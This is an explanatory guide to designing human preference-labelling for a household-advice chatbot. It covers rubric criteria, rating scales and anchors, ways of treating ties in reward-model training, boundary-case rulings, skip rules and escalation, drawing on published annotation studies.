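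Evidence on smaller edits comes mostly from tests with language models as judges, so it is only a rough guide to what helps people. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o more context and three example essays, of high, medium and low quality, and had it score each criterion separately. On word choice in one essay task, its tau with human raters rose from 0.44 to 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means the model and the raters ordered about 78% of essay pairs the same way, up from 72%. In another test, the researchers reduced the number of examples for an overall score from 10–18 to three. Agreement fell slightly on the two tasks where the original examples came with explanations and rose on the one where they did not, so the explanations may have mattered more than the number of examples.

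Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few words of example to each criterion made model judges agree slightly more with human experts. Macro F1, a measure of how well one set of verdicts reproduces another, where 1 is perfect, rose by 0.012 to 0.036. When they had a language model expand the criteria, agreement fell by 0.15 to 0.22. They suspect the longer text changed the meaning and emphasis of the original criteria.

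An edit can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the clauses on which five model judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The household company should therefore check whether a new wording brings reviewers closer to its specialists' answers, as well as whether reviewers agree more with each other.

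Examples are also risky, because people imitate them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of questions and other test items written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a pattern of words, and about 60% of the workers' items had the same pattern. In one dataset, every example about the duration of events used "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions. When the researchers tried two of the tasks without examples, the patterns were much rarer.

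Those workers were writing items, and it is plausible but not shown here that reviewers comparing responses are influenced in the same way. If the better answer in every example tells the user to call a professional, reviewers may start to reward that advice wherever they see it. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, so the company could include one in which the user can safely do the job alone.

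### A rubric for the household project

The company's trained reviewers judge accuracy while ordinary users judge tone, so this rubric leaves tone out:

> Choose the answer that serves the user better. Ignore tone, length and formatting, which other people judge. An answer is **safe** if following it would not injure anyone or cause serious damage or loss. Instructions for changing a light switch fail if they don't say to turn off the power first. An answer is **accurate** if its claims are true and it corrects false beliefs that affect the answer. Ignore mistakes that would not change what the user does. An answer fails if it agrees that a dry stain means the leak has stopped. An answer is **useful** if the user could act on it, because it covers the question or asks for a fact it needs. An answer fails if it says "call a professional" with no reason and no first step. If only one answer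 is safe, choose it. Otherwise, choose the answer with fewer or less serious mistakes. If the two are equal on mistakes, choose the more useful answer. Look up any claim you doubt, but not with a chatbot.

Safety is pass or fail, so that a trivial difference in risk cannot outweigh everything else. Reviewers using this rule judge whether a mistake would change what the user does, instead of applying the InstructGPT test of whether an answer is "slightly" less truthful.

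Suppose a user writes: "I'm putting $5,000 into savings at 4% a year and leaving the interest in. How much will I have after ten years?" Response A works through the calculation year by year, suggests checking the account for fees, and arrives at $7,000. Response B gives only the total, about $7,401, in a single line.

Both answers are safe, so reviewers move to the second rule. Response A adds $200 every year and leaves out the interest earned on earlier interest, which makes its total $401 too low. That mistake could change how much the user decides to save, so it counts, and reviewers choose B. They do not compare usefulness, where A would have done better. If A's total had been right and one row had been off by one cent, they would have ignored the mistake and chosen A under the third rule.

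Under the InstructGPT rule, reviewers would have to decide whether a total 5% too low is only slightly wrong, and whether savings are as high-stakes as loan applications. With the household rubric, they only have to decide whether $401 would change what the user does, though they may disagree about that too. A short definition did not raise agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so the company should give its reviewers the rubric along with worked examples like this one, with the reasoning written out.

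## Choosing the scale, the anchors and the tie rule

Reviewers who apply the household rubric to the savings question choose Response B because A's total is $401 too low. The company must also decide whether reviewers record how much better B is, and what they enter when they have no preference.

### Four scales in use

| Scale | What the reviewer enters | With no preference, the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
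| Forced choice | A or B | picks one anyway |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine outputs | gives them the same rank |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Confidence, on nine points, that one summary is better | can express indifference |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | One of six degrees of preference, or "neither response is valid" | leans one way anyway |

A forced choice is the quickest to make, and every label fits the Bradley-Terry formula. However, a guess looks the same in the data as a considered judgement. If reviewers pick the longer answer when they are unsure, the reward model learns to reward length.

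Ranking yields more comparisons per prompt. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had reviewers rate each output from 1 to 7 and then rank them all, and encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. These comparisons are not independent, because ranking A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so ranking them gives about as much information as 18 or 19 separate either-or choices. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together solved this.

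A confidence scale shows which labels to trust most, but reviewers use it differently. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each reviewer, above which they expected that person's labels to match the researchers' labels 80% of the time. They used only labels above the threshold to choose between finished reward models, but trained on all the labels because the less confident ones still helped, though less.

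Strength of preference also predicts whether people will repeat a choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare responses on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" labels. Ten people is a small group, but the finding fits the approach of Stiennon and colleagues, who selected more strictly for testing, where a wrong label distorts the result, than for training.

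The six-point scale in HelpSteer3-Preference has no midpoint, but reviewers could reject both responses. Wang and colleagues removed a comparison if any of its three to five reviewers did so. This strict rule would remove 14% of comparisons with three reviewers and 23% with five if each reviewer independently rejected 5% of pairs.

Reviewers could instead score each answer separately, and the company could then compare the scores. This produces ties whenever the scale is too coarse to show a difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model judge's separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while its direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised the share of correct decisions from 60.5% to 80.6%. Human scores can also tie at the top of the scale. In the 2020 OpenAI study, reviewers gave 45% of the best summaries a perfect 7 for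 overall quality, so the scores alone cannot rank those summaries against each other.

### Anchors for the points on a scale

An anchor is a description or example that defines one point on a scale. Stiennon and colleagues had reviewers rate individual summaries on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and wrote anchors for scores of 1, 4 and 7.

| Score | Accuracy | Overall quality |
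|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely wrong, invented, or the opposite of the post | Terrible |
| 4 | At least one substantial claim that the post lacks or contradicts | Acceptable, with much room for improvement |
| 7 | Nothing incorrect or misleading | Excellent |

The accuracy anchors describe something reviewers can look for in the text. A summary can score no more than 5 for accuracy if it contains any statement, however small, that the post does not support. Without this cap, one reviewer might take off one point for a wrong age and another might take off three. The anchors for overall quality are weaker, because "terrible" and "excellent" only rename the ends of the scale. The researchers supplemented them with real summaries that they had scored themselves, with explanations.

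Graders can disagree even when the anchors look specific. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model and two people with legal training grade the same 120 legal answers from 1 to 5. A 5 required the right conclusion, sound reasoning and correct citations. A 4 allowed minor gaps in the reasoning or one weak citation. The model gave nine answers a 4, and both people gave all nine a 5.

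Overall agreement between the people and the model was still high, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.845. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The model had given 99 of the 120 answers either a 1 or a 5, so the score of 4 had little effect on the overall figure. Comparing the two people would not have revealed the problem either, because they agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.979. Qian and colleagues saw it only when they broke the results down by score. Merging 4 and 5 raised exact agreement from about 78% to 86% without changing any verdict, because both scores counted as a pass.

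The results don't show who was right about the nine answers. The disagreement probably arose because "minor" and "weak" leave the grader to decide what counts. The same rubric has firmer anchors for questions about amounts of money: 5 for the exact figure, 4 for an answer within 1% and 3 for one within 10%. Response A to the savings question is 5.4% too low, so it would score 3, and two graders with a calculator would have little reason to disagree.

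### When two vendors use one scale differently

Reviewers from different vendors can also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's reviewers labeled the general, scientific and programming questions, and their labels clustered around "better" in one direction or the other. Translated's reviewers labeled the questions in other languages, and their labels clustered near the middle. The standard deviation was between 1.9 and 2.1 for Scale AI's three sets and 1.7 for Translated's.

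Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its reviewers, deliberately or not, to give firm judgements, while Translated's reviewers hedged more. Or the questions in other languages may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Those questions came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when models were weaker and people may have asked simpler things.

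The programming questions also came from ShareGPT and still drew strong preferences, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. But programming questions may be harder than the others in that collection. No set of questions went to both vendors, so the data cannot separate the effect of the vendor from that of the questions. A company that hires two vendors can check for a difference between them by giving both the same 50 or so comparisons.

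The difference is harmless if training uses only the direction of each preference. But if training gives strong preferences more weight, the firmer vendor's reviewers have more influence on the chatbot, perhaps only because of how their vendor trained them.

### Four meanings of a tie

A reviewer who enters a tie may mean any of four things, and training the reward model to score the two answers equally has different consequences for each.

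| Meaning | Household example | Effect of training on equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both answers say a kilowatt is 1,000 watts | The chatbot may give either, as it should |
| Equally bad | Both agree that a dry stain means the leak has stopped | Nothing discourages either answer |
| Cannot tell | The answers give different pressures for a boiler, and the reviewer can't find the manual | A dangerous error may look harmless |
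| Not comparable | One repair is cheaper and the other lasts longer, and the user gave no budget | The conflict looks like indifference |

Projects often merge some of these. InstructGPT's reviewers used ties both for outputs of similar quality and for flawed outputs when they couldn't tell which would do more harm. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), reviewers had a "tie" option for equally good responses but a single option for "both bad" and "cannot judge", which makes it impossible to count how often both models failed.

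"Equally bad" differs from the others because choosing it partly means judging the answers against an outside standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) give a simple model of this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A person who perceives the quality of the two answers as qA and qB, and accepts nothing below r, rejects both when the larger of qA and qB is less than r. Changing r can change the number of rejections without changing which answer is better, because that depends only on qA and qB.

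In an analysis of 1.26 million votes from Arena, where visitors can choose "tie" or "both are bad", the same voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote. All the votes compared models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period. For the same pair of models, it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change either. Arena's visitors work without a rubric, so trained reviewers might change less. Still, a label that means "neither is good enough" needs its own anchor, and the company should include some unchanged pairs in every batch to check whether reviewers' standards have changed.

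The "both are bad" button also prevents the reviewer from recording a preference. One unacceptable answer can still be worse than another, for instance if it would flood the kitchen and the other would only waste an afternoon. The reviewer should be able to record both that the answers are unacceptable and which one is better.

Conflict also needs a separate label, because it can leave two options incomparable rather than equivalent. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish indifference, where two options are equivalent, from incomparability, where neither is better but they are not equivalent. Incomparability can come from missing or ambiguous information, or from a real conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues note that developers usually discard both kinds.

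A single score can hide the difference between two equivalent options and two that are better in different ways. Suppose each repair has one score for cost and one for durability. Two identical repairs differ by (0, 0), while a cheap repair and a lasting one might differ by (2, −2). Both pairs of differences add up to zero, so a reward model that adds the scores treats them alike. Drago and colleagues add a "not comparable" outcome that becomes more likely as the spread between the differences grows. With a sensitivity to conflict of 1, a weight for indifference of 1 and a base weight for incomparability of 0, their formula gives the identical repairs a 48% chance of "equivalent" and the conflicting ones a 78% chance of "not comparable". *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also separates conflict from indifference, and finds that ignoring ties makes learning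 less efficient.

A written order of priority among the criteria settles many conflicts before reviewers need the tie rule, but it can't settle conflicts within one criterion, such as when each of two repairs is more useful to a different user.

### What people's draws reflect

Leaderboards usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, so their rating systems move the two models' ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this practice on three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Skipping the rating update after draws improved predictions of later votes, draws included, by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

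Draws depended more on the question than on how close the two models' ratings were, which made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

This seems to conflict with Lee (2026), who reports in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that ties are more common between models that win about equally often against each other. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of Arena votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The gap mostly held when they compared pairs whose scores were similarly close. Pairs of models that worded their answers more alike also tied more often. These results may help explain the apparent conflict, because two models can have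 the same rating but write very different answers, and ties may come from similar answers rather than similar ratings.

When people did choose between related models, their votes were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. The size of this effect depended on how Bakshi and colleagues handled ties. For versions of one model, votes were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted when they dropped ties, and 1.19 times when they counted each tie as half a win for each version.

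The household company will compare answers from its own chatbot, often to short factual questions, so it should expect plenty of ties. Many ties would not by themselves mean its reviewers were careless. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers are equivalent, and as a loss of resolution when people agree that one is better. The company needs test items with equivalent answers as well as items with a clear winner, because with only clear winners it could not spot a reviewer who never marks a tie.

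### What training does with ties

Many developers drop ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they trained InstructGPT's reward model. The six-point scale of HelpSteer3-Preference has no tie option, but Wang and colleagues average the three labels that agree most and round to the nearest whole number, which can produce a zero, meaning a tie. They keep these ties in the public release but leave them out of reward model training.

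Those zeros reflect disagreement rather than shared indifference. Wang and colleagues exclude comparisons whose three remaining labels are more than two points apart, so a zero can only occur when two reviewers found one response slightly better and the third found the other slightly better. The labels −1, 1 and 1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a slight preference.

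Dropping ties can remove a large part of a dataset. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers on several criteria in a fixed order, much like the household rubric, and discarded pairs that were equal on all of them. This left 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons.

Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each answer. *CoArena* (2026) describes a leaderboard that counts both ties and "both unacceptable" verdicts this way, though it stores the latter under their own label. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists the option of counting a tie as a full win for each answer. Suppose 100 reviewers judge one pair, and 50 choose A, 20 choose B and 30 declare a tie.

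| Treatment of the 30 ties | Wins counted for A and B | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 50 and 20 | 0.92 |
| Half a win each | 65 and 35 | 0.62 |
| A full win each | 80 and 50 | 0.47 |

Davidson's model, from 1970, instead treats a tie as a third outcome. Let a and b be the strengths of the two answers, which are e raised to the power of their scores, and let v set how common ties are:

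P(A wins) = a / (a + b + v√(ab))

P(tie) = v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab))

With v at 0.5 and both strengths at 1, the chance of a tie is 0.5/2.5, or 20%. If the strengths are 4 and 1, the square root of their product is 2 and the denominator is 6, so A wins 67% of the time, loses 17% and ties 17%. A is still four times as likely to win as to lose, as in the Bradley-Terry model. When v is 0, there are no ties and A wins 80% of the time.

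For the 100 reviewers above, fitting v to that one pair gives a score difference of 0.92, the same as dropping the ties. Fixing v at 0.5 lowers the difference to 0.78, because 30 ties are more than the model then predicts, and bringing the scores closer together raises the predicted number.

Davidson's model does not distinguish "equally good" from "equally bad", because two answers with strengths of 100 each tie 20% of the time, as do two with strengths of 1. An older model by Rao and Kupper assumes that people declare a tie when a difference is too small to notice, so it doesn't cover a large difference they lack the knowledge to judge. With a single value of v, neither model reflects the finding that easy questions produce more ties.

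Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested how ties affect training. Ordinary DPO cannot represent a tie, so they labelled one answer in each near-equal pair as the winner, which made the trained models worse at translation and summarisation. When they used the same pairs as ties, in versions of DPO built on Davidson's or Rao and Kupper's model, performance did not suffer, and the models stayed closer to their starting point. In the ideal case, training on a tie leaves the relative odds of the two answers unchanged. This is harmless if both answers are good, but if both are bad, the chatbot goes on giving them in the same proportions unless other labels discourage them.

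The tied pairs in that experiment came from automatic scores, not from people declaring a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports gains from modelling ties and names the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a video reward model with a tie-aware method because the ordinary one often gave tied pairs quite different scores. The case for modelling ties is reasonable, but there is still little evidence from human-labelled ties between chatbot answers.

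### A scale and tie rule for the household project

The company's accuracy reviewers could work with this text, which follows the order of priority in the rubric:

> Choose one: A much better, A slightly better, no difference, B slightly better, B much better. **Much better** means only one answer is safe, or only one contains a mistake that would change what the user does. **Slightly better** means both contain such mistakes but one has fewer or less serious ones, or they are equal on mistakes and one is more useful. **No difference** means you checked safety, mistakes and usefulness and found the answers equal on all three. Don't choose it because you are unsure. If you can't decide, choose **could not check** or **better for different users**, and say why. Also tick **neither is good enough** if each answer is unsafe or contains a mistake that would change what the user does, but still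 record which is better, if either is.

In the savings example, B is much better because only A contains a mistake that matters. If only one of two correct answers about clearing a blocked sink names the tool, that answer is slightly better. When both answers say the ceiling is safe to paint, the reviewer chooses "no difference" and ticks the box.

With these anchors, each rating records which part of the rubric decided the choice, so a second reviewer can check it. The drawback is that some large gaps count as slight. If one answer would cause a fire and the other a small leak, both are unsafe, so the first is rated only "slightly" worse. The company can accept this as long as it trains on direction alone and uses strength to choose test items and study disagreements.

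The company should store every label as the reviewer entered it, and should not average labels until it knows how it will use the result. If 30% of the 40,000 accuracy labels turn out to be "no difference", leaving them out of training would discard 12,000 labels. The company could train one reward model without them and another that includes them using Davidson's model, then see which better predicts labels that neither was trained on. It should leave pairs marked "could not check" or "better for different users" out of both training sets until someone has resolved them. Where neither answer is good enough, a specialist can write a correct one, which is preferred to each of the originals and so gives the reward model two useful comparisons.

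Ordinary users judging tone need only three options: A, B or no preference. A tie is also an opinion, so the company reports ties as a percentage alongside the votes for each answer.

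## Handling boundary cases, skips and escalation

A boundary case is an item on which two careful readings of the rubric lead to different labels. Under the household rubric, for example, instructions for changing a light switch are unsafe if they don't say to turn off the power first. Suppose an answer tells the user to unscrew the cover plate, turn off the power and then disconnect the wires. One reviewer passes it because the power is off before the user touches a wire. Another fails it because removing the plate exposes live terminals.

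The company can settle many boundary cases before production, but it also has to decide who takes over when a reviewer can't or shouldn't judge an item. The scale already lets reviewers mark a pair "could not check" or "better for different users", but nobody is yet assigned to resolve those pairs.

### Finding boundary cases before reviewers do

One method is to take an item with an obvious label and gradually change one feature until the label flips. In the light switch answer, that feature is the position of the warning.

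| Where the answer says to turn off the power | Label |
|---|---|
| Before any other step | Safe |
| After removing the cover plate, before touching the wires | Staff disagree |
| After disconnecting the wires | Unsafe |
| Nowhere | Unsafe |

Only the second row needs a ruling. Two or three staff members should label the variants separately, because one person working alone won't notice that a colleague would put the boundary in a different place.

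Staff can also look for conflicts between criteria. Suppose one answer about a blocked sink explains how to use a caustic cleaner but doesn't mention gloves, and the other is only "call a plumber". If the rubric ranks safety first, the nearly empty answer wins. Staff who find that result absurd can fix the definition of "safe" before reviewers run into the problem. To collect real examples, staff could score 200 pairs on each criterion separately. Criteria conflicted in about one in ten PRIMEAPE comparisons, and at that rate 200 pairs would include around 20 conflicts.

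Criteria can also overlap. In *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku et al., 2026), doctoral students checked whether questions put to an AI tutor matched one of 11 kinds of risk. Of the cases where they rejected a category or called it borderline, 23.4% involved confusion between "cognitive" and "metacognitive" risk. A tutor creates cognitive risk by giving away the answer and metacognitive risk by leaving learners no chance to check their own work, and a single reply often does both. In the household rubric, a missing step could count as a mistake or only make the answer less useful. Mistakes rank above usefulness, so how a reviewer classifies the missing step can decide the comparison.

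Invented items cover only the problems that staff think of, so staff should also read real prompts. If one prompt in 200 raises an unforeseen problem, about 100 of the 20,000 comparisons will contain it. Staff who read 600 randomly chosen prompts have a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). Once they know about a problem, they can find more examples by searching for phrases such as "is it OK to just".

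### Writing a ruling

A ruling records the item, the competing readings, the decision, the reason and the scope (the other items the ruling covers). Reviewers will rarely see the same item again, so they depend on the reason and the scope.

In HelpSteer2, for example, some users addressed the model as ChatGPT, although it was a different model. Wang and colleagues told reviewers to judge how well the response did the task and to ignore whether it accepted being called ChatGPT. They also told reviewers to skip "Hi ChatGPT, who created you?", which is about the assistant's own identity, but to judge "Who created ChatGPT?" as usual.

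A reason for a decision is less useful when reviewers can't tell which other cases it covers. Hazra and colleagues accepted a question from a student who says "I know Newton's second law is F=ma²", because a student could plausibly make that mistake. They rejected one that begins "If the integral of sin(x) is cos(x)", because it presents an error as correct knowledge. But the physics question does that too, so a reviewer who has studied both decisions still can't tell whether to accept a third question of this kind.

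The household company could write these two rulings:

| | Light switch | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The answer says to remove the cover plate, turn off the power, then disconnect the wires. | For $5,000 at 4% a year over ten years, one answer gives $7,401. The other adds interest monthly and gives $7,454. |
| Competing readings | Safe, because the power is off before the user touches a wire. Unsafe, because removing the plate exposes live terminals. | $7,454 is a mistake, because the user said "a year". It is a fair assumption, because many accounts pay interest monthly. |
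| Decision | Unsafe. | Equal on mistakes, so choose the more useful answer. |
| Reason | People follow steps in order, and a screwdriver can slip. | A difference of $53 after ten years would not change how much the user saves. |
| Scope | Any warning that comes after the step it guards against. Not a warning that comes late in the answer but before the danger starts. | Savings estimates where the user hasn't said how often the account pays interest and the totals differ by less than 1%. Not debts or tax forms. |

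The 1% limit is arbitrary, but it gives every reviewer the same cutoff. The answer of $7,000 from the earlier example is 5.4% too low, so it still counts as a mistake. Each ruling should have a number and a date so that the company can tell which labels came before it. If reviewers need a ruling often, it probably belongs in the rubric, which the company will revise after the pilot.

### Three examples for each criterion

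For each of the 11 risks, Hazra and colleagues gave their reviewers one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline example, each with the correct label and an explanation. They illustrate a safe and an unsafe reply with a student who is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. The table below adds an invented borderline reply and a matching set for the household project.

| Example | AI tutor | Household chatbot |
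|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | Has the student put 2 into the equation and check | Says to turn off the power before the first step |
| Clearly unsafe | Says that x is 5 and supplies the full working | Never mentions the power |
| Borderline | Says that 2 is wrong and supplies the first step, 3x = 15 | Says to turn off the power after removing the plate |

Reviewers learn what the criterion is about from the clear examples and where its boundary lies from the borderline one. The household company has three criteria, so it needs at least nine examples. These should cover different topics, because if every safety example involves electricity, reviewers may think the safety criterion applies only to electrical hazards. Hazra and colleagues also used a practice round, a group discussion and a qualification test, so their results don't show how much the examples helped.

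### Items that reviewers should not rate

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had reviewers check each task against a list of flags before rating it. If any flag applied, reviewers did not rate the task. Several flags came with examples of when they applied and when they did not.

| Flag | Do not rate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | A real person's address or phone number | An email to an imagined person |
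| Another language | A task that requires fluency in it | "Can you speak French, mon ami?" |
| Programming | Finding a bug in C++ code | Explaining how Python and C++ differ |
| The assistant itself | Which licence covers its outputs | Who made ChatGPT |
| Copyright | Song lyrics, word for word | What inspired a song |

Other flags covered events after July 2024, responses over 2,000 words, abilities the models lacked, and requests for unsafe content. Reviewers had to skip unsafe requests whatever the user's purpose, including a novelist's question about how a hero could build a makeshift bomb.

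Some flags kept tasks from going to the wrong reviewers. For example, the programming flag applied to every part of the dataset except the programming questions, which had specialist reviewers.

A company should check what such a list removes before copying it. One flag covers medical, legal, financial and insurance advice. In the household project, it would remove most of the questions about health and money, where the company specifically wants better answers.

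In HelpSteer2, reviewers rated tasks that required internet access, and ranked a response that acknowledged having no access above one that made up facts. Reviewers for HelpSteer3-Preference flagged these tasks instead of rating them. This saves time, but a chatbot can no longer learn from the labels to admit that it lacks access.

In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues told reviewers to reject an item if fact-checking took more than 15 minutes. Reviewers also rejected items that were unclear, required specialised knowledge or contained a refusal from either model, and any item they did not feel confident judging. At $25 an hour, 15 minutes of checking costs $6.25, more than the average of $5 for a finished comparison, so a limit makes sense. But claims that take a reviewer a long time to check are also hard for users to check. The household company could apply the same limit but send the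 item to a specialist instead of rejecting it.

### The routes an item can take

| Route | Trigger | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The rubric and rulings settle the choice | Reviewer | 15 minutes of fact-checking |
| Label with a flag | The reviewer can choose, but a rule is unclear or gives an odd result | Reviewer labels; the editor of the guidance reads the flag | Two working days |
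| Skip | The item contains private data, has text missing or is not a household question | Reviewer; the project manager checks a sample | Two minutes; weekly check |
| Specialist | The choice depends on expert knowledge, or checking would take over 15 minutes | An electrician, plumber, nurse or accountant | Three working days |
| Adjudication | Reviewers still disagree after a third label, or each answer suits a different user | One named member of the product team, who writes down the reason | Five working days |

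Pairs marked "could not check" go to a specialist, and those marked "better for different users" go to adjudication. If 5% of the 20,000 comparisons need a specialist for 15 minutes each, the company has to pay for 250 hours of specialists' time. Items that miss their deadline should stay out of the training data until someone resolves them. The company should count these items by topic, because otherwise a shortage of nurses could remove health questions from the data without anyone noticing.

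Hazra and colleagues assigned a senior researcher in learning sciences to resolve disputes. Three online workers judged whether each item matched its risk category, and the majority decided. The researcher saw an item only when the workers gave three different answers ("aligned", "not aligned" and "unsure"), which happened on 152 of 3,600 items, or 4.2%. The researcher's workload was small partly because the majority vote settled two-to-one splits.

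The researcher also reviewed 57 items that subject students had accepted as valid but doctoral students had found to be in the wrong category. The researcher removed 21 and kept the other 36, flagging them as fitting more than one category. A flag like this suits usable items that someone may later want to exclude.

### Escalating when reviewers disagree

Reviewers can't escalate a problem they haven't noticed, so many projects also escalate when labels differ. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had three people score each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If the scores differed by more than 2 points, as 0 and 3 do, two more people scored it. The average was 3.41 reviewers per response. If every response had either three or five reviewers, and p is the share with five, then:

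3(1 − p) + 5p = 3.41

p = 0.41 / 2 = 0.205

So about a fifth of the responses were escalated. If some received only one extra reviewer, the share was higher, up to 41%.

Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores closest to one another. The extra scores help when one reviewer was careless, but they don't help when only one reviewer was careful. Suppose a response wrongly agrees that the dry ceiling is fine to paint. Three reviewers give it 4, 3 and 0, and the two extra reviewers give it 3 and 4. This method drops the 0, although it came from the only reviewer who noticed the mistake.

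The rule also makes reviewers appear to agree more than they do. Five people scoring at random would pass, because at least three of their whole-number scores from 0 to 4 must fall between 0 and 2 or between 2 and 4, and so lie within 2 points of one another. Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project. During that time, the researchers and their vendor clarified edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, and removed labels from unreliable reviewers. These figures can't separate the effect of clearer instructions from the effect of dropping scores that disagreed.

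The household company plans two accuracy labels per comparison. If the two reviewers choose different answers a fifth of the time, a third label for each disputed pair adds 4,000 labels. To stay within its 40,000 accuracy labels, the company would have to cut the project from 20,000 comparisons to about 18,200. When the reviewers disagree about safety, it should send the pair straight to a specialist instead of collecting a third label, because a two-to-one vote isn't a reliable way to judge whether a repair could electrocute someone.

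### How skip rules fail

When reviewers can skip freely, difficult items become underrepresented in the data. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 household comparisons need expert knowledge, and reviewers skip 60% of these and 5% of the rest. That leaves 800 expert comparisons and 17,100 others, so the expert share falls from 10% to 4.5%. The chatbot then has less data to learn from on the questions where users most need help.

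Reviewers may also apply the same skip rule very differently. In PRIMEAPE, reviewers rejected 245 of 2,450 comparisons. They rejected 57% of the Spanish comparisons, 49% of the French and 13% of the Norwegian, but none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba. All six sets used translations of the same 20 prompts. The models' responses differed between languages, and some may have been refusals, but gaps this large suggest that reviewers disagreed about when to reject. If a company used these data to compare its chatbot's Spanish with its Hindi, the result would partly reflect which comparisons reviewers had rejected.

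A ban on skipping causes the opposite problem. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Google had previously let them skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. The new instructions read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. They could still skip prompts if much of the information was missing, or if harmful content required a special consent form.

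One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. Google replied that reviewers also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because reviewers were rating only the parts they understood.

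Google's defence is reasonable if the form has separate questions for format and accuracy, and if whoever uses the ratings also reads the notes. PRIMEAPE's form had separate questions about five qualities, each with an "I am not sure" option, so a reviewer could judge the writing without guessing at the facts. If a form collects only an overall rating, an opinion about formatting looks the same as an opinion about medicine. Even ratings used only for measurement can do harm, because they may lead developers to choose the wrong version of a model. The contractor's objection holds only if skipped items go to someone better qualified, because otherwise skipping doesn't improve accuracy.

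Google had faced a similar complaint in 2023 about Bard, as Gemini was then called. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quoted guidelines that let reviewers rely on what they knew or on a quick web search, and told them they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug.

If the household company banned skipping and its reviewers did no better than chance on the 2,000 expert comparisons, about half of those labels would be wrong. The errors would probably favor the answer that sounds more confident, because people tend to trust that answer when they can't check a claim, and the reward model would learn the same bias.

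The company should therefore allow skips, require a reason for each and send items that need expertise to a specialist. Paying only for finished labels gives reviewers a reason to guess, while paying as much for a skip as for a label encourages them to skip anything difficult. Hourly pay weakens both incentives.

The company should also compare reviewers' skip rates, which is fair only if everyone receives a random mix of items. If the team skips 4% on average, a reviewer with 200 items should skip about eight, and would rarely skip more than 14 by chance. Someone who skips 24 may have misunderstood the rule or may need more training. Someone who skips none is also unusual, because at the average rate only about one reviewer in 3,500 would do so by chance. That reviewer may know enough about houses, money and medicine to judge every item, but is more likely to be guessing.

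## Running the pilot and reading the disagreement

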